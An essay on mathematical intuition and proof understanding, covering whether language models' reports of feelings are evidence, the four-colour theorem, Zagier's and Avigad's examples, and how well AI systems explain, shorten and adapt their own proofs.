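A language model may write that an approach "feels right" or that a step is "clearly true". If a mathematician said this, we would normally believe they had such an experience. We have much less reason to believe it of a model, because models learn from text in which people constantly describe their thinking this way. A model that predicts such text well will produce the same sentences in the same places, whether or not it feels anything. Companies also train models in how to talk about themselves, so a model's denial of feeling is weak evidence too.

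Models can be wrong about how they work even in simple cases. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, described a textbook method of addition that it had not used. A model's account of a feeling could similarly come from mathematicians' memoirs.

A model's report that a proof "feels right" may still be informative about the proof. In 2022 Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found that large models could often estimate how likely their own answers were to be correct, so the report might express a useful internal estimate. Woods argues in a doctoral thesis that human intuitions are "epistemic feelings", which arise when the mind monitors its own processes. If so, a model could do the monitoring without having the feeling, and its reports would be useful for the same reason as ours.

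Better evidence would show that a report depends on what is happening inside the model. In 2025 Jack Lindsey at Anthropic inserted the internal pattern for a concept into a model while it was running, and asked whether it noticed an unusual thought. The best model tested, Claude Opus 4.1, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. It can't have copied those answers from its training text, because that text contained no information about which concept Lindsey would insert. But this doesn't show that the model feels anything, since a thermostat's reading also depends on its internal state and few people think that a thermostat feels warm.

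Susan Schneider and Edwin Turner have proposed keeping a system from learning anything about consciousness and then seeing whether it comes up with ideas about inner experience by itself. This would remove the most obvious reason for distrusting what it says. But it would be very hard to do with a language model, because people mention how things seem to them in almost everything they write, including their mathematics.

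## What mathematicians mean by understanding a proof

A student can check every line of a proof and still not know why it works, which line matters most, or what to change if the theorem changes slightly. People often say that such a student lacks intuition for the subject. In *Mature Intuition and Mathematical Understanding*, D'Alessandro and Stevens define this intuition as a capacity for fast, fluent, reliable and insightful inference. It need not come with any particular feeling.

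In his 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*, the mathematician William Thurston argued that the purpose of mathematics is understanding, and that mathematicians succeed when they help people think more clearly about it, not when they meet a quota of theorems. One of his examples was beginners who have a computer print the first 10,000 primes and then find that they didn't really want the list. Another was the four-color theorem, which is about coloring maps.

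### A proof that nobody could survey

The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that regions sharing a border have different colours. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken announced a proof in 1976 and published it in 1977.

They supposed that some maps need five colours, and considered one with the fewest regions. Such a map can't have a region with only three neighbours. If it did, we could merge that region into one of its neighbours, and the resulting smaller map would need only four colours. After colouring the smaller map, we could separate the region again. Its neighbours would use at most three colours, leaving the fourth free for it.

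Many maps have no region with so few neighbours. Appel and Haken therefore listed more than a thousand arrangements of regions and proved that a smallest map needing five colours would have to contain at least one of them. A computer then ruled out each arrangement, which took about 1,200 hours.

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that accepting this result meant changing the concept of proof. Until then, he thought, mathematicians had always been able to survey a proof, reading all of it and seeing that it established the theorem. He imagined a group of Martian mathematicians that includes a genius called Simon. At first the others can check Simon's proofs. Later Simon announces results whose justifications are too long for anyone to follow, and the others begin to write "Simon says" as a step in their own proofs. Tymoczko saw no difference in logical form between this and an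 appeal to a computer, though he thought people had better evidence that computers were reliable than the Martians had for Simon.

A proof checker can largely remove the worry about reliability, and in 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof of the four color theorem. But some mathematicians had complained that they couldn't understand the earlier computer proof. The number theorist Michael Harris, writing in the Boston Review in June 2026, quotes Frank Bonsall, who thought personal understanding was the essential element of a proof and was impossible if part of the argument was "hidden away in a box". Thurston believed that few people had seriously doubted the theorem and that the controversy reflected "a continuing desire for human understanding of a proof". Gonthier's work made the theorem more certain but did little to satisfy that desire.

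### Plans, abilities and methods

Poincaré wrote that most mathematicians want to know why the steps of a proof come in one order rather than another, as well as whether each step is correct. They don't think they have understood a proof if its steps seem "engendered by caprice".

Gupta and Pruthi (2026), in *Beyond World Models*, illustrate this with a one-sentence proof that Don Zagier published in 1990. The theorem is that every prime that leaves remainder 1 on division by 4 is a sum of two squares. For the prime 13, the proof works as follows:

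1. List the triples of positive whole numbers for which *x*² + 4*yz* = 13. They are (1, 1, 3), (1, 3, 1) and (3, 1, 1).
2. Pair them up by a rule with three cases. One case replaces (*x*, *y*, *z*) with (*x* + 2*z*, *z*, *y* − *x* − *z*) whenever *x* is less than *y* − *z*. The rule pairs (1, 3, 1) with (3, 1, 1) and leaves (1, 1, 3) alone. For every prime of this kind it leaves exactly one triple alone, so the number of triples is odd.
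3. Now pair them differently, by swapping *y* and *z*. Since the number of triples is odd, at least one has no partner, which means that its *y* and *z* are equal. Here it is (3, 1, 1), so 13 = 3² + 4 × 1 × 1 = 3² + 2².

Each step is easy to check, but the rule in the second step seems unmotivated. Gupta and Pruthi note that many mathematicians can verify this proof but still struggle to understand it.

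According to Yacin Hamami and Rebecca Morris, understanding a proof means reconstructing the plan behind it. For the induction about odd numbers, that means seeing why a sensible person would split the claim into a first case and a step to the next number, and would handle the step by comparing neighbouring sums. Most readers of Zagier's proof can't reconstruct its plan, because they can't see why anyone would choose that rule.

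According to Avigad (2026), in *Mathematical Understanding*, understanding a proof involves seeing how somebody could have discovered it. The reader doesn't have to find out how the author actually did. So a person can understand a proof that a machine found by blind search, as long as some sensible plan would also have led to it. If no such plan exists, Hamami and Morris's account implies that people can check the proof but never understand it. This may be true of some of the equations that EQP derived for the Robbins problem.

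Avigad himself takes understanding to consist of abilities. If a teacher says that a student understands complex analysis and we ask what this means, the teacher will probably mention problems the student can solve and theorems the student can apply. Avigad compares two proofs that multiplying two sums of two squares always gives another sum of two squares. For example, 5 is 2² + 1², 13 is 3² + 2², and their product, 65, is 4² + 7². The first proof multiplies everything out and rearranges it:

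(*a*² + *b*²)(*c*² + *d*²) = (*ac* − *bd*)² + (*ad* + *bc*)².

This is easy to verify, but it gives no hint of how anyone thought of *ac* − *bd*. The second proof uses numbers of the form *a* + *bi*, where *i*² = −1, and calls *a*² + *b*² the norm of such a number. The norm of a product is the product of the norms, and

(*a* + *bi*)(*c* + *di*) = (*ac* − *bd*) + (*ad* + *bc*)*i*.

The mysterious expressions are now just the two parts of a product. Avigad observes that even experts get a warm feeling from this proof.

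Understanding the proof also lets them adapt it. If we replace *i* with a square root of −2, the same argument proves that the product of two numbers of the form *a*² + 2*b*² also has that form. For example, 3 is 1² + 2 × 1², 11 is 3² + 2 × 1², and their product, 33, is 1² + 2 × 4². Someone who understands the proof should also realise that it doesn't carry over to cubes, where the claim is false. Both 2 and 9 are sums of two cubes, but 18 is not.

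One objection to explaining understanding in terms of abilities is that abilities are only outward signs of it. Education researchers often distinguish procedural knowledge, such as being able to carry out a calculation, from conceptual knowledge, which explains why a student can cope with new problems. Avigad replies that an account of abilities can also explain how students cope with new problems, because some abilities depend on others. For instance, adding long numbers depends on adding single digits and keeping track of their places.

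Ned Block's lookup machine is a harder case, because if its makers had stored good answers to every question about a proof, it would seem to have the abilities and therefore the understanding. But the abilities Avigad describes are open-ended, and a stored table fails at the first question its makers did not foresee. This answer is good enough for real systems, which constantly face new questions, but it would not satisfy Searle, who thought that no performance was enough for understanding.

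Jessica Carter treats understanding as a relation between an agent and a selected part of mathematics. It typically involves unification, abstraction, visualization and mechanisms, but can't be reduced to any one of them. In the theorem about odd numbers, picturing the dots is visualization, and the way each L-shape enlarges the square is a mechanism. Seeing the odd numbers as differences between consecutive squares is abstraction, and connecting them with the differences between consecutive cubes is unification. Someone might have two of these and lack the others. On Carter's account, then, the question of whether a machine understands the theorem may have no yes-or-no answer.

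Yehuda Rav was more concerned with what a proof contains. *Mathematics in the Age of the Reproduction of Intelligence* (Enayat, 2026) retells a thought experiment that Rav published in 1999. A company sells a machine called PYTHIAGORA, which answers "true" or "false" to any mathematical question. If proofs only served to establish truth, mathematicians could stop proving things and ask the machine. Rav thought this would be a disaster, because mathematicians develop their methods and concepts by looking for proofs. He compared proofs to the roads of a bus network and theorems to the stops. The two proofs about sums of squares support his view, since they prove the same theorem but only one introduces the norm.

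Enayat points out that PYTHIAGORA now looks rather modest, because AI systems supply proofs as well as answers. We can investigate whether those proofs contain methods that people can use elsewhere.

### Seven questions about one proof

In 2012 Juan Pablo Mejía-Ramos and colleagues, who study mathematics education, proposed a way of testing how well undergraduates understand a proof. It has seven parts. Applied to the induction about odd numbers, they might look like this:

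| What the part tests | Possible question | Good answer |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of terms and statements | What does the theorem state for *n* = 5? | 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 + 9 = 25 |
| Logical status and framework | Why may the proof assume that the first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*²? | It is proving that if the claim holds for *n*, it holds for *n* + 1 |
| Justification of claims | Why does adding 2*n* + 1 give the next square? | (*n* + 1)² = *n*² + 2*n* + 1 |
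| Summary of the main idea | Why does the proof work, in a sentence? | Each odd number is the gap between two neighbouring squares |
| Structure | What are the parts, and how do they fit together? | The case *n* = 1 starts the chain, and the induction step extends it to every *n* |
| Transfer | What do the first *n* even numbers add up to? | *n*(*n* + 1), because the gap to (*n* + 1)(*n* + 2) is 2(*n* + 1), the next even number |
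| Illustration with examples | What does the induction step do when *n* = 3? | It adds 7 to 9 and gets 16 |

The first three parts concern single statements, and the other four concern the proof as a whole. A proof checker does the work of the third part perfectly and some of the work of the second, since it keeps track of which assumptions are in force. It does nothing that corresponds to the last four.

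### Whether a machine understands its own proof

AlphaProof's network produces only tactics and an estimate of the remaining work, so it cannot answer most of these questions. A general language model can answer all of them, but correct answers would be weak evidence of understanding because this theorem is in many textbooks. A better test would use a new proof, preferably one the model found itself. If understanding consists of abilities, we can test it by asking the model to explain the proof, shorten it, adapt it and use its ideas elsewhere.

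Models have often explained their proofs badly. Daniel Litt, quoted in Bessis's *The fall of the theorem economy*, found that in the first round of First Proof readers could usually identify the main ideas in the human solutions, but that in the AI solutions these were "often completely unclear". The human authors also tended to invent useful terms and objects, while the models "usually just plow ahead". In August 2026 Tao still found that AI proofs often dwelt on trivial points and rushed through the most original part, or even obscured it.

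Tao also thinks that a proof can be too polished. A human author may apologise for a step or prove a lemma with unusual care, which alerts readers to a difficulty. AI-written text can make a hard step look as easy as a routine one. As a young mathematician, Tao covered a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain with frustrated notes, but working through such papers taught him how Bourgain thought. Bourgain clearly understood the mathematics, so a model's poor explanations are only weak evidence that it doesn't understand its proofs.

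Shortening a proof is easier to measure, because a proof checker can confirm that the new version is still valid. Cutting the Riemann hypothesis proof to less than 1/200 of its length is impressive, but Claude worked with people to do it, and deleting repetition takes much less understanding than finding a better argument.

Turning a proof into something others can build on is more demanding. The company Math Inc used AI to produce a 200,000-line Lean proof of Maryna Viazovska's results on packing spheres in 8 and 24 dimensions. Bessis reports that the proof lacked a clear set of definitions and lemmas for others to use, so Mathlib's maintainers could not simply add it. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich calls the missing work canonization, which means converting a one-off formal proof into general, reusable mathematics. This can change the definitions and sometimes even the theorem. Before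 the second round of First Proof, Bessis judged that the best models could do almost none of this by themselves.

Machines have done better at adapting proofs. In First Proof's second round, three of the systems worked out how to extend Schwartz's argument about Möbius bands to surfaces that stretch. Adapting a proof, even someone else's, requires identifying which of its steps depend on the original assumptions.

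The best example of transfer comes from Paul Erdős's question of how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. In Quanta Magazine's *Live from ICM 2026* (2026), Kontorovich recounts that an OpenAI model found a construction disproving the expected answer. A week later, mathematicians used techniques from the construction to settle another question, the sum-product problem.

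That problem concerns how many different results we get by adding or multiplying pairs from a set of numbers. The numbers from 1 to 10 give 19 different sums but 42 different products. The first ten powers of 2 give 19 products but 55 sums. The conjecture was, roughly, that for large sets at least one of the two counts must be almost as large as the number of pairs, and the mathematicians proved it false.

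So a machine's proof can contain a method in Rav's sense. But people applied the method to the sum-product problem, so this case doesn't show that the model had identified other uses for it. Models often apply techniques from the literature to new problems, but there is less evidence that they identify what is reusable in their own proofs.

On Avigad's account, current models seem to understand their proofs partially and unevenly. The models may do better on Hamami and Morris's account. For example, the model in Ganguly and colleagues' system divides a theorem into parts and can write down its reasons, so there is an explicit plan to reconstruct.

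A stricter test would give a model one of its own new proofs in a fresh conversation and require it to identify where the proof uses each assumption, prove a stronger version, and find the step that fails if we drop an assumption. A proof checker could verify the stronger version, and experts could grade the rest. The model's explanation wouldn't have to match the way it found the proof. Poincaré, for example, could explain his theorem about Fuchsian functions without knowing why the idea had come to him on an omnibus.

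### Proofs that nobody has understood

Even if a machine passed such a test, people might still not understand its proof, and for some mathematicians, human understanding is what matters. In *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Collas (2026) describes human understanding as the product of mathematical work, and theorems and proofs as its residue. At the panel that Quanta Magazine recorded, Akshay Venkatesh questioned whether proof is the central activity of mathematics. He thinks of his own work more as telling a story, with proofs as part of its grammar.

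Harris argues that mathematicians look for reasons, and that reasons count as mathematics only if people can share them freely. He also thinks people need a shared culture to establish that they understand one another. Andrew Blumberg, one of First Proof's organisers, told Harris that readers expect a working mathematician to write in good faith because the mathematician's reputation is at stake, whereas a machine can produce "an endless succession of wrong proofs".

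A proof checker rejects wrong proofs, so Blumberg's point mainly concerns informal proofs. The point about culture is harder to answer, because a good explanation depends on knowing what the audience already finds obvious. But models have learned a lot about what mathematicians find obvious from their writing, and people also learn mathematics from books by authors they have never met, so sharing a culture is probably a matter of degree.

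Bessis, who left research mathematics to found a machine-learning company, bases his argument partly on his own work. The hard part of what he considers his second-best theorem was sensing that something like it should be true and finding definitions that made it easy to express, rather than proving it or working out the exact statement. Mathematicians nevertheless give the best jobs to the people who prove the hardest theorems. Bessis thinks this worked well while solving a famous problem was reliable evidence of a new idea, which it no longer is because of AI.

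In his view, a correct proof that nobody can understand adds nothing to mathematics. He expects formal mathematics to split into an intelligible part, such as Mathlib, and a part he calls "Mathslop", which contains results that people know to be true through proofs no human has understood. He described a scenario in which an AI lab produced a two-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, though he didn't expect exactly that to happen. The real proof came within the year and was more than eight times as long as the one he described.

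That case also suggests that Bessis's claim is too strong. In 1976 Gary Miller devised a test for prime numbers that always gives the right answer if the generalized Riemann hypothesis is true. The Lean code proves this generalized version as well as Riemann's own hypothesis. Miller's result and many other theorems that assumed the generalized hypothesis therefore hold unconditionally, whether or not anyone understands why the hypothesis is true. Bessis accepts that unintelligible proofs may be valuable in other ways, and settling these theorems is a considerable benefit.

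A more general reply to Harris and Bessis is that they describe what people want from proofs, not what a proof needs. Tao helps to separate the two by listing mathematicians' goals, which are to solve a problem, verify the solution, communicate it clearly, have the community digest it and finally make it part of the standard theory. Progress on one goal used to bring progress on the others, so counting solved problems was a reasonable way to measure progress on all of them. AI can now solve a problem and have a checker verify the solution before anyone can explain it.

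This reply seems right for formal proofs, since their definition doesn't involve a reader, but it is less convincing for informal ones. Avigad points out that the formal version of an ordinary proof can be extremely long and that a single error would invalidate it. Readers who trust the informal proof do so because they understand it, without having checked the formal version, even in their heads. Bessis similarly argues that published papers are full of mistakes, but that most can be fixed because the authors' ideas made sense. So if a machine offers only an informal proof, somebody has to understand it well enough to judge whether its gaps matter.

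### Correct proofs and valuable ones

Understanding also affects a proof's value. In *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, Weatherall and Wolfson (2026) call a proof formally correct if someone could translate it into a formal system, and epistemically valuable if it does what mathematicians need proofs to do. They argue that a proof can have either property without the other.

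Correctness is not enough to make a proof valuable, because a correct proof may establish something of no interest. Pantsar, for example, imagined a program printing a million theorems, most of them uninteresting. Weatherall and Wolfson add that a proof must also help mathematicians understand the structures they study, so even a correct proof of an interesting theorem could lack value. Their argument is convincing, though it follows largely from their definition of value.

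They have three arguments that formal correctness is not necessary:

- No single formal system can set the standard. Gerhard Gentzen proved that ordinary arithmetic is consistent, and by Gödel's second theorem nobody can carry out that proof within ordinary arithmetic.
- Mathematicians hardly ever settle a dispute by formalizing the argument. They look for counterexamples, try the new method on other problems and compare it with what they already know.
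- Failed proofs can be extremely valuable.

Gentzen's proof can still be formalized in a stronger system, and Weatherall and Wolfson do not expect to find an accepted proof that cannot be formalized in any system. Scholze's request for a check in Lean suggests that the habit described in the second argument may be changing.

Weatherall and Wolfson's best example of a fruitful failure comes from Poincaré. While founding the subject now called algebraic topology, he claimed that a certain way of counting holes was enough to identify the three-dimensional sphere. He then found a space with the same count that isn't a sphere, and replaced the claim with a more careful question, now known as the Poincaré conjecture. Grigori Perelman proved it in 2003. Weatherall and Wolfson count three Fields Medals for work that grew out of the mistake, and a fourth that Perelman declined.

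One could object that the mistake was not valuable as a proof, since it did not justify believing anything. Weatherall and Wolfson agree that only correct arguments can ultimately justify belief, but they say the justification comes from the whole process of proposing, testing and repairing arguments. They are probably right about how mathematicians become confident, but the example is better evidence for a claim about research, which includes much besides proving, than for a claim about proofs.

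Weatherall and Wolfson conclude that a text written by AI is "essentially sterile" until a mathematician engages with it. They accept that the same applies to the work of a lone genius who solves a problem and never tells anyone, so the defect is not specific to machines. Mathematicians engaged with the construction of points at unit distance within a week, so by this standard it is no longer sterile.

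### Intuition after the result

Venkatesh told the panel that mathematicians know what is right long before they fill in the details of a paper, and that gaining this intuition is the most enjoyable part. When a machine produces the details first, people have to find the intuition afterwards. Kish Bar-On and Friedman (2026) therefore argue in *Rethinking Mathematical Intuition in the Age of AI* that AI relocates intuition instead of abolishing it. They say mathematicians used intuition mainly to anticipate results, and can now also use it afterwards to interpret a result, reconstruct how it works, criticise it and fit it into what they already know. They define intuition as a family of capacities for orienting and evaluating mathematical work and making it intelligible.

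The work on decks of cards fits this description, since the mathematicians discovered the cube only by interpreting AlphaEvolve's program.

People were already looking for the ideas behind each other's proofs. Years after Zagier published his strange rule, Alexander Spivak found a picture that explains it. A square of side *x* has a rectangle with sides *y* and *z* attached to each edge, like the sails of a windmill, so the total area is *x*² + 4*yz*. Except in one special case, there is exactly one other way to divide the same outline into a square and four equal rectangles, and Zagier's rule switches between the two. The proof had seemed arbitrary, but the picture reveals a natural idea behind it, and a reader can now see how someone might have thought of it.

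Mathematicians working with AI use intuition before the machine's search as well as after it, because they still need to anticipate results when they set it up. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of such mathematicians, describes how they turn their intuitions into instructions about where a program should search and how it should score the results. It also warns that a program of a thousand opaque lines can answer a question without improving anyone's understanding.

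Kish Bar-On and Friedman's definition doesn't limit interpretation to people either. A model can orient the work by suggesting a promising approach, and it can make a proof intelligible by explaining it well. Bessis expects machines to eventually surpass people at interpretation too, since he sees nothing magical about the human brain. To understand a proof, people would still have to work through the machine's explanation, as students do with theorems their teachers already understand.
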